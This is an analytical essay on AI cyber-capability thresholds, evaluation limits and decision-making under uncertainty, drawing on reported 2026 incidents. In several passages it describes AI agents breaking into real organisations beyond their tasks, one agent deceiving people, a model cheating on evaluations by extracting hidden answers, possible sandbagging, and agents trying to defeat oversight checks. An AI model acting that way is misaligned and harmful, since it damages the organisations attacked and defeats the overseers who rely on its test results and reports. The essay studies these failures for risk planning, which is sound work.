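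Others were much slower. OpenAI's agents left their first message on 12 May, and an OpenAI team saw some of this activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people handling the response did not know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. OpenAI says that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody had turned it on for these tests.

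Anthropic's first incident happened in April, and the company found it in late July. It had managed to contact two victims, and neither had noticed anything.

We can estimate how much speed is worth. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) multiplies the rate at which defenders detect an attacker, *λ*, by the average time the attacker needs to get past one barrier, *τ*. If *λτ* is above 1, detection is typically faster than the attack. In the simplest case, where both times are random and exponentially distributed, the chance of passing *n* barriers undetected is

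(1 / (1 + *λτ*))^*n*.

RAND asks for eight layers at its highest security level. If those layers are independent and *λτ* is 3, an attacker gets through about once in 65,000 attempts. If AI makes the attacker nine times faster and detection stays the same, *λτ* falls to ⅓ and the attacker gets through once in ten attempts. If defenders also become nine times faster, the odds return to their original level.

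Defenders can also slow the attacker by delaying large transfers, locking accounts or asking for human approval before risky actions. The attacker may have to go slowly anyway to avoid raising an alarm. These measures require far fewer resources than matching the attacker's skill. However, competition gives companies a reason to drop them, as it does with other controls.

### What the incidents imply about access

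None of these models was better than humans at everything. Claude broke into real companies with basic techniques and found no complex flaws. Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws, but they also disrupted one another's work and spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI was not running. So a system can cause a serious security failure without being better than humans at everything. These cases are little evidence about whether such superiority would be enough to cause one.

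Access mattered in every case, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. AISI had granted internet access, Anthropic and its testing partner had left it open by mistake, and OpenAI's agents got it through a service that OpenAI had let them use.

The incidents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that people will withhold access. These three organisations understand dangerous AI capabilities better than almost anyone, and they were testing for hacking. If they left routes open, an ordinary company that gives an AI agent access to its systems will probably do so too. OpenAI had tried to withhold internet access, but its agents used their skill at finding flaws to get it.

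Like Yampolskiy's list of security failures, these cases leave out the limits that worked. Anthropic's review gives some idea of the overall rate, at six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but it is unclear how many of the other runs gave Claude any open route to the internet.

The maintainer's refusal shows that a person can defeat a capable model's attempt to deceive them, but it is only one case. Even if such attempts succeeded one time in five, four out of five maintainers would refuse.

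The evidence on weight theft is indirect. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its incidents, and OpenAI's account includes no report of weight theft. But agents with administrator access to a research cluster have already completed some of the steps needed to steal weights. A physical limit on outgoing data would still have obstructed them, because they exploited flaws in software.

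### Ability and the disposition to use it

A model that can break into a network will not necessarily try. METR examined 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent quickly joined in, even though agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Most of the agents were copies of the same model, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain why some refused.

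The agents that joined the group were only trying to pass a test, and many thought that helping the group would eventually help them do so. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agent at AISI, however, did deceive people, although nobody had told it to.

This is some support for the instrumental convergence thesis, because the agents were pursuing an ordinary goal when they collected passwords and access that would be useful for many purposes. It is weaker support for the claim that a model would steal its own weights, because a copy of the weights would not have helped these agents pass ExploitGym. We don't know how they would have behaved if it had.

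Anthropic's three models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this but acknowledges that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reasonably describes the open connection, but it doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after recognising that the company was real.

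The setting also affects how a model tends to behave. After the attack, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. Planners should therefore not assume that the test results apply to products, or that a model that behaves well in a product will also behave well in a research cluster, which may be much closer to the weights.

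The number of agents also matters, as in Cohere's calculation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and 700 joined the attack. If a hundredth as many had joined, there would still have been seven, although seven agents might never have found one another or achieved as much as 700 did together.

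## Whether a dangerous threshold can be recognised before it is crossed

Developers set capability thresholds so that stronger safeguards will be in place before a model can do serious damage. This works only if somebody can tell when a model is approaching a threshold. In the summer of 2026, some models broke into real organisations while testers were still measuring the models' capabilities.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

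A test result is a lower bound on a model's capability. Breaking into a test network without cheating shows that a model can break into that network, but a model that fails may still be able to do it with different tools, different instructions or more time.

Weak elicitation can hide what a model is able to do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its testers try to avoid this. They first try the model on a few practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set and check that it had enough tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. This takes at least a week or two, but a criminal group with a stolen model could spend a year on it. AISI also found that models kept making progress with every tenfold increase in computing, so any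 budget limit probably hides some ability.

Testers may also lack tools that a later user will have. OpenAI's most serious cyber threshold, as quoted by Jackson and colleagues, refers to a "tool-augmented model", so a model that fails with basic tools may still reach that threshold with better ones.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw it reason about the evaluation environment. Sol was probably not sandbagging, since it broke rules to raise its scores, but a model that can tell when it is being tested could also choose to lower its scores.

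Finally, a test can lack tasks hard enough to show the limit of a model's ability. A model that completes the hardest task gets the top score whether it is slightly or vastly more capable than the task requires.

### Three measurements of one model

METR's main measure is the time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, rather than the 80 per cent in AISI's hacking results. METR fits a curve to the results on tasks of different lengths. We can write the chance of success on a task that takes an expert *t* hours as

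P = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P is one half.

Suppose *k* is 1 and the longest tasks take 16 hours. A model with a horizon of 50 hours should complete about 76 per cent of those tasks, and a model with a horizon of 200 hours about 93 per cent. If the suite has ten such tasks, the second model will on average complete fewer than two more than the first, so a little luck could hide the fourfold difference in their horizons.

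This is why METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it was using. The uncertainty was already large below that level. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

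| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, this difference equals about a year and a half of progress, and it comes entirely from the scoring rule.

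Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That rule makes sense for measuring how much ordinary software work Sol can do. A security team has more reason to care about the cheating, since an intruder also looks for flaws in the system around the task. But the 270-hour figure doesn't measure hacking skill either, because stealing the answer to a long problem may be easy.

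METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead concluded from the long-term trend and from other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. METR had reasoned similarly about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model whose horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was in line with the trend. This reasoning is sensible while progress is steady, but it would miss a model that suddenly jumped ahead.

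METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the models could complete tasks ten times as long in about a year, and a test suite with no longer tasks than that could not measure their limit.

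The models did much worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. So, at least for now, developers can't solve the shortage of good tests by having models write them.

### What a passed test is worth

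Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. The test detects the capability 70 per cent of the time when it is present, and raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when it is absent. Of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability, and the test misses 90 of them. The other 700 lack it, and 630 of those pass. Altogether 720 models pass, and the chance that one of them has the capability anyway is

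(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125.

The pass reduced the probability that the capability is present from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent. This is useful evidence, but far from proof that the capability is absent. An alarm would not have been proof either, since it would have raised the probability only to 75 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how good the test is at detecting the capability:

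| Chance that the test detects the capability | Chance that a model which passes has it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% |
| 70% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 10% | 30% |

In the last row, the test raises an alarm equally often whether or not the model has the capability, so a pass is no evidence either way. This could happen if a model recognised the test and hid its ability, even if the test had worked well on earlier models.

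Repeating the test helps only if the second test could catch what the first one missed. If the two results are independent, a second pass reduces the probability from 12.5 to about 4.5 per cent. If both tests lack the same tool, or the model recognises both as tests, the second pass may add nothing.

The starting probability matters too, and it should rise as models improve. If it is 60 per cent instead of 30, the same pass leaves a probability of one in three. So a developer that keeps using the same test should find each pass less reassuring than the last.

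### From a failed test to a claim of inability

Some developers use test results to argue that a model is unable to cause a certain harm. Researchers call this an inability argument, and it can form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In one published example, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked either the stealth or the awareness of its situation needed to do so.

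Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that this conclusion went further than the evidence. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

The reviewers deliberately looked for reasons to reject the case, and they judged it by the standard for deploying a model, although DeepMind may have intended it only as research. Even so, the gap they found is what we would expect if a test that a model fails gives only a lower bound on its capability.

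### Anthropic in May 2025

A developer can also act before its tests give a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

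Anthropic said it had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4. It had not established that Opus 4 had the ability. In one of its trials, people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model averaged 63 per cent, and those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent. Writing a plan is much easier than laboratory work, so the result suggested a possible danger but did not prove that the model had passed the threshold.

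Some of the safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that monitored conversations and blocked dangerous biological and chemical information. To protect the model weights, Anthropic also required two people to authorise access, allowed only approved software on the relevant machines and began to limit how fast data could leave. This limit works in much the same way as the one in the SL5 draft.

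Anthropic acted on doubt, so it did not have to locate the threshold. But it could do this only because its tests still distinguished between models. It decided that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the new safeguards and that Opus 4 did not need those of the next level up. If every model had reached the top of every test, Anthropic would have had no such basis for choosing a level.

### Astra in August and September 2026

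OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model meets the Critical threshold if it satisfies either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, with no human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

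On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra met this threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights, and monitored its written reasoning wherever it worked as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new rules. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this could be the first time a leading developer had promised to slow down one of its models over cyber risks.

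On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold. Its evidence came from several sources:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training.
- OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, which had become public more recently. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
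- In tests that experts led, Astra built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser when someone opened a web page, and another that turned an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control.

These results are persuasive evidence that Astra can find and use new flaws. The evidence that it can do so across a wide range of systems is weaker, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system in detail.

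For the release, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. In tests designed to get around the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Automatic monitors can stop Astra if it appears to be acting without authorisation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

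OpenAI recognised the danger in time to act before releasing Astra to outside users. But the warning came late for the risk that the model might steal its own weights, because Astra already had most or all of the relevant abilities inside OpenAI when the tests revealed them, and OpenAI tightened the controls on it only afterwards. Nobody has said at what point in training Astra crossed the threshold, and a test of a finished model can't show this.

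OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol. In OpenAI's simulated cyber tasks, a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Better training could well explain this. But METR had written in June that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders can't tell from the test scores which explanation is right, and METR says that finding out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

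### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic has a threshold for AI research that looks easier to check. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal by then. In August 2026 it said it didn't believe its models had reached this point.

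METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall estimate was about double, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

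If AI caused 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it increased the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate, slightly below the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The published figures are consistent with her view but don't establish it.

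The baseline is also uncertain. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. It also warned that the scores cover only tasks that are easy to check. In the public report, Anthropic left out most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't settle these points themselves.

A precise number clarified the disagreement but did not resolve it. The result also depended on which models people counted. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone who tracked only the public models would have had a weaker warning.

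### Whether trends can give warning

A forecast that extends a trend to predict when a threshold will be crossed can quickly become outdated. AISI, for example, first estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and later models did better than even the faster trend predicted.

Suppose a developer wanted new defences in place before this length grew eightfold, which takes three doublings. It would have 24 months under the first estimate and about 14 under the second. A project to build a data centre that was on schedule under the first estimate could be most of a year late under the second.

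Other forecasts have been wrong in the same direction, including AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range. Researchers also measure how well models do without writing out their reasoning, called chain of thought (CoT), which matters for security because monitors often rely on reading it. An earlier study, using data up to April 2026, predicted that the time horizon for work without CoT could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the limit of what the test can measure.

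These cases may give a one-sided impression, since people notice when a model arrives early. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on test scores greatly overestimate what AI does in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives him some support. It estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure was 35 per cent. That is much worse than we would expect from models that can do a week's work in METR's tests.

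Naam is probably right about research inside a company, where tasks depend on context and success is hard to define. His argument applies less to finding and exploiting software flaws, because an attacker can quickly check whether an exploit works, as in a test. It may also apply to staying hidden in a busy network, for which nobody has comparable trend data.

The general direction of METR's trend seems fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated it to account for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were less reliable, and one plausible kind of error would shift them all by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, this would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little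 over four months.

But equal multiples on the chart don't always represent equal gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason for caution about trends that rely on older models, whose horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes.

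Even a perfect forecast of time horizons wouldn't show when a dangerous threshold will be crossed, because developers don't define their cyber thresholds in hours. Someone would first have to show that a model with a horizon of, say, 200 hours could defeat a particular set of defences. Dean's workshop poll was one small attempt to make that connection.

### What the thresholds leave open

Jackson and colleagues compared companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026 and found that most were not based on specific threat models. They also found that governments' cyber thresholds were vague or very general. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The right-hand column below lists some of the things a tester would still have to decide.

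| Company | What the model must do | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks | How much help is significant |
| Google | Give "sufficient uplift" to high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much harm is severe, and how to estimate it |
| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | Which people to test, and what other tools they may use |
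| Magic | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days by at least ten times | What that costs without the model |
| Meta | Break into a fully patched company network from start to finish, far more cheaply than hired criminals or very quickly | How cheap or fast it must be |

Meta starts from a harmful outcome and describes how an attacker would bring it about. This is closer to a threat model, so a security team could compare it with its own network. Magic's tenfold reduction is the most precise number, but to measure it, testers would need to know what attackers pay today, and most of that market is secret.

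*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition, which makes it difficult for an outsider to say that a company has crossed them. The scores involve judgement and cover only written policies, so actual practice could be better or worse.

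Stelling and colleagues also recommend safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. The margin has to cover whatever growth may occur before the next test. With six months between tests, a measure that doubles every 8 months grows by a factor of about 1.7, and one that doubles every 4.7 months by about 2.4. A company can calculate this margin only if the threshold is set on a numerical scale, and most of the thresholds in the table are not.

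Experts haven't agreed on better definitions. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) include the question of how much risk to accept among the field's unsolved problems, and they find no stable scientific consensus that companies could rely on.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is more specific than most, but people can still disagree about what "hardened" means. OpenAI used the word for the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, but Irregular reported that Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both reports can be correct if the targets had different protections. A developer would need to know what those protections were before using either result to judge its own servers.

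## How to decide when the threshold cannot be located

A developer that can't tell whether its model has crossed a dangerous threshold still has to decide what to do with the model. Suppose it can proceed as before, proceed with much stronger safeguards, or hold the model back. The table lists an invented loss for each option, in units that combine delay, expense and damage.

| Option | Threshold not crossed | Threshold crossed |
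|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 |
| Proceed with strong safeguards | 10 | 30 |
| Hold | 25 | 25 |

The safeguards add a loss of 10 whether or not the model is dangerous, and they prevent most but not all of the damage from a dangerous model. Holding adds a loss of 25 in either case because of the delay.

### Three rules, three answers

The best-known rule is to minimise expected loss. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected loss is 100*p* for proceeding, 10 + 20*p* for using the safeguards, and 25 for holding. Proceeding is therefore best when *p* is below 0.125, using the safeguards is best between 0.125 and 0.75, and holding is best above 0.75.

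This rule assumes the developer can put a number on *p* and that all the losses belong on one scale. The number can be very rough, because the safeguards are the best choice over a wide range of *p*. This weakens the standard objection that under deep uncertainty *p* is only a guess, and a company that wants to proceed will guess low.

Another rule, minimax, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst losses are 100, 30 and 25, so the minimax choice is to hold the model back. The rule needs no probabilities, which is an advantage when none are available. But it also leaves out probabilities that people do have, so the choice would be the same even if the chance of danger were one in a billion.

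The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option for the actual situation. If the model has not crossed the threshold, proceeding is best, and the regrets are 0 for proceeding, 10 for the safeguards and 25 for holding. If it has, holding is best, and the regrets are 75, 5 and 0 in the same order. The largest regrets are therefore 75, 10 and 25, so the rule selects the safeguards.

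This assumes that a choice should be judged by how far it falls short of the best one available, so adding an option that nobody wants can change the answer. Suppose the developer could also destroy the model, losing 60 if it was safe and nothing if it was dangerous. The largest regret from using the safeguards rises to 30, while the largest regret from holding stays at 25. The rule therefore switches to holding, even though it would never select destroying the model.

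Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what to do. More testing won't necessarily help. With the imperfect test described earlier, a pass left a 12.5 per cent chance of danger and an alarm raised it to 75 per cent. At both probabilities, the safeguards tie exactly with another option. A developer minimising expected loss could therefore choose the safeguards whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing for this decision.

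A better test would be worth paying for. If it caught the capability 90 per cent of the time instead of 70, the developer could proceed after a pass and hold after an alarm. With the same 30 per cent starting probability, the developer's expected loss would fall from 16 to 11.5.

### How good the safeguards have to be

The most disputed number in the table is the 30. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the safeguards to fail against a system far enough beyond the threshold, making the loss 110, the full damage plus the wasted cost of the safeguards. Using safeguards would then be worse than proceeding in both columns, leaving only the choice between proceeding and holding. Under expected loss, that choice changes at a probability of 25 per cent.

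The safeguards don't have to be very good to remain worthwhile. They are the best choice for some values of *p* if their loss against a dangerous model is below 70, and they are the minimax regret choice if that loss is below 50. So the planner needs to know only whether the safeguards would prevent a good part of the damage. This is fairly believable for a physical limit on outgoing data that protects against stolen weights, but much less so for a rule that relies on one tired employee to refuse the model's requests.

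### Repeated steps towards an unknown threshold

Developers face this choice again with every more capable model. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. If a developer has safely reached 50, the threshold must be in the upper half, so a further step of 10 has a 10/50, or 0.2, chance of crossing it. From 80, the same step has a 10/20, or 0.5, chance. Each safe step makes the next step of the same size riskier, because the range that must contain the threshold has shrunk.

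Other assumptions give quite different results. Under an exponential prior, the probability that the threshold lies beyond *x* halves each time *x* rises by 50 points, and never reaches zero. Under a heavy-tailed prior, that probability falls more slowly at high values, for example as 50/(50 + *x*). All three priors give an even chance that the threshold is below 50.

| Risk of a step of 10 | From 0 | From 50 | From 80 |
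|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Exponential | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A developer that minimises expected loss one step at a time will proceed freely at first under the uniform prior and add strong safeguards once it passes 20. Under the heavy-tailed prior, it will start with those safeguards and drop them once it passes 20, even though its safe history is the same.

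People who say that every previous model turned out fine are therefore relying on something like the heavy-tailed prior. That is reasonable if the danger may not exist at any level of capability. It is less reasonable for a threshold such as the ability to break into a well-defended company. Skilled human teams can already do this, so the threshold can't be arbitrarily far away.

Taking smaller steps doesn't reduce the risk of crossing the threshold. Under the uniform prior, the total risk of going from 50 to 60 is 0.2, whether in one step or ten. Small steps help only if somebody notices the crossing and can stop before going much further.

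The absence of any reported crossing is also weak evidence when a crossing would probably go unnoticed. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has already crossed the threshold, and that people would have noticed by now in only one such case in five. If no one has noticed a crossing, the chance falls only to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.70), or about 26 per cent. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for two months before they attacked Hugging Face, so a one-in-five chance of noticing may not be too pessimistic.

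### Promises made in advance

An if-then commitment lets a developer decide its response in advance without predicting when that response will be needed. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describe the tests in such a commitment as tripwires rather than forecasts. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this structure, requiring sufficient safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and during development as well for a model with Critical capability. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

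Deciding in advance helps because the company doesn't yet have a finished product it wants to sell. But the result depends heavily on how the company words the condition for acting. If *p* is 0.4, a company that has promised to act only once tests show the capability will proceed without the safeguards, with an expected loss of 40. A company that has promised to act unless it can rule the capability out will use the safeguards, with an expected loss of 18. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both acted because they couldn't rule the capability out.

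A tripwire also has to test for the abilities that would make a model dangerous. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracked only risks that met five criteria, including that they be measurable. It put sandbagging, undermining safeguards and autonomous replication into a research category because it was still developing threat models and tests for them. That is understandable, but these are among the abilities a model would use to steal its own weights undetected.

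Mengesha and colleagues think governments also need to know well in advance who would act if a model crossed a threshold, and with what authority.

A safety margin, which means stopping some distance short of the estimated threshold, works well when the estimate is precise. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 100 and the developer accepts a 5 per cent risk of crossing it, the developer can go as far as 81. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the developer has to stop at 5, which is almost the same as holding.

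### Measures that work in many futures

Robust decision making starts from the options instead of the probabilities. The planner tests each option against many possible futures, looks for one that does tolerably well in most of them, and works out what would make it fail. In the loss table, the expected loss with the safeguards is at most 10 above that of the best option for any value of *p*, compared with 25 for holding and 75 for proceeding. The safeguards would fail this test if a dangerous model could get through most of them, so the planner should watch for signs of that, such as a hired attack team repeatedly getting through.

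Planners already use such methods for American defence and Dutch flood protection. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to use them for AI. Their example is Britain's risk register, which had pandemic influenza at the top from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

Their method is to identify what a government must be able to do in a crisis, without judging which crisis is most likely. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers today, for example, someone would have to detect it, some agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. A planner can check whether the government has these capabilities without estimating the probability of an escape.

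Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks using AI. To avoid choosing only the scenarios that came to mind, they sorted each kind by three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm was intended, and looked for a scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers. For each scenario, they asked whether each government capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then rated the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

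The researchers did the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of their 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. Most of the decision rules they tried gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. If that held up in a larger study, a government could start on those capabilities before deciding how cautious to be.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because four of the five rules used the same cutoff, counting any capability with an effectiveness of at least 2. The fifth counted only capabilities rated 3, meaning they could stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32 per cent and ranked first. The ranking therefore depends on whether a government wants measures that usually help or measures that occasionally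 stop the crisis.

Mengesha and colleagues found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities and had no substitute for any of them. If that is right, preparing most but not all of the 12 may achieve very little. These scenarios also relied less on existing institutions than the biological and cyber scenarios did. The team regards all of these results as illustrative, which is appropriate given how few ratings it had.

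### Outcomes missing from the table

So far we have assumed that the table has the right columns. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the central difficulty with advanced AI is that analysts can't list the events they want to assign probabilities to. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined.

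They propose that one team write detailed catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American terrorism insurers already do something similar. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The exercise specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind speed.

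In the simplest version of the mathematics, catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate, and

expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event.

Suppose the writers produce two scenarios. The underwriters expect the first once in 100 years, at a cost of $10 billion, and the second once in 500 years, at a cost of $200 billion. The expected loss is $0.1 billion plus $0.4 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. An analyst who used only past events, and found neither kind among them, would have estimated zero.

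Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the two teams independent, presumably so that people don't assign high probabilities to their own stories. They also expect detailed scenarios to reduce exaggerated fears, because a writer who has to supply every step may find some of them implausible.

If-then commitments also need a concrete account of the threat. For example, a developer might promise to shut a model down if it could help someone make a biological weapon. Carpenter and colleagues ask what such a weapon would look like and how anyone would use it. Testers need some answer to these questions to know what to test.

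The process helps people imagine more events, but it can't show how many remain unimagined. If an AI could think of attacks that no human would, a team of human writers would systematically miss the ones that matter most. Asking AI systems to write scenarios as well might help, but the developer would then be relying on a system like the one it was worried about. Some measures, such as holding a model back or training it without an internet connection, don't need the list because they prevent many bad outcomes that nobody has described.

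### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Under an if-then commitment, the developer normally proceeds until a test gives it a reason to stop. Under a safety case, it waits until it has an argument for proceeding. When the evidence is too poor to show much either way, the developer follows the default, which is to proceed under an if-then commitment and to wait under a safety case.

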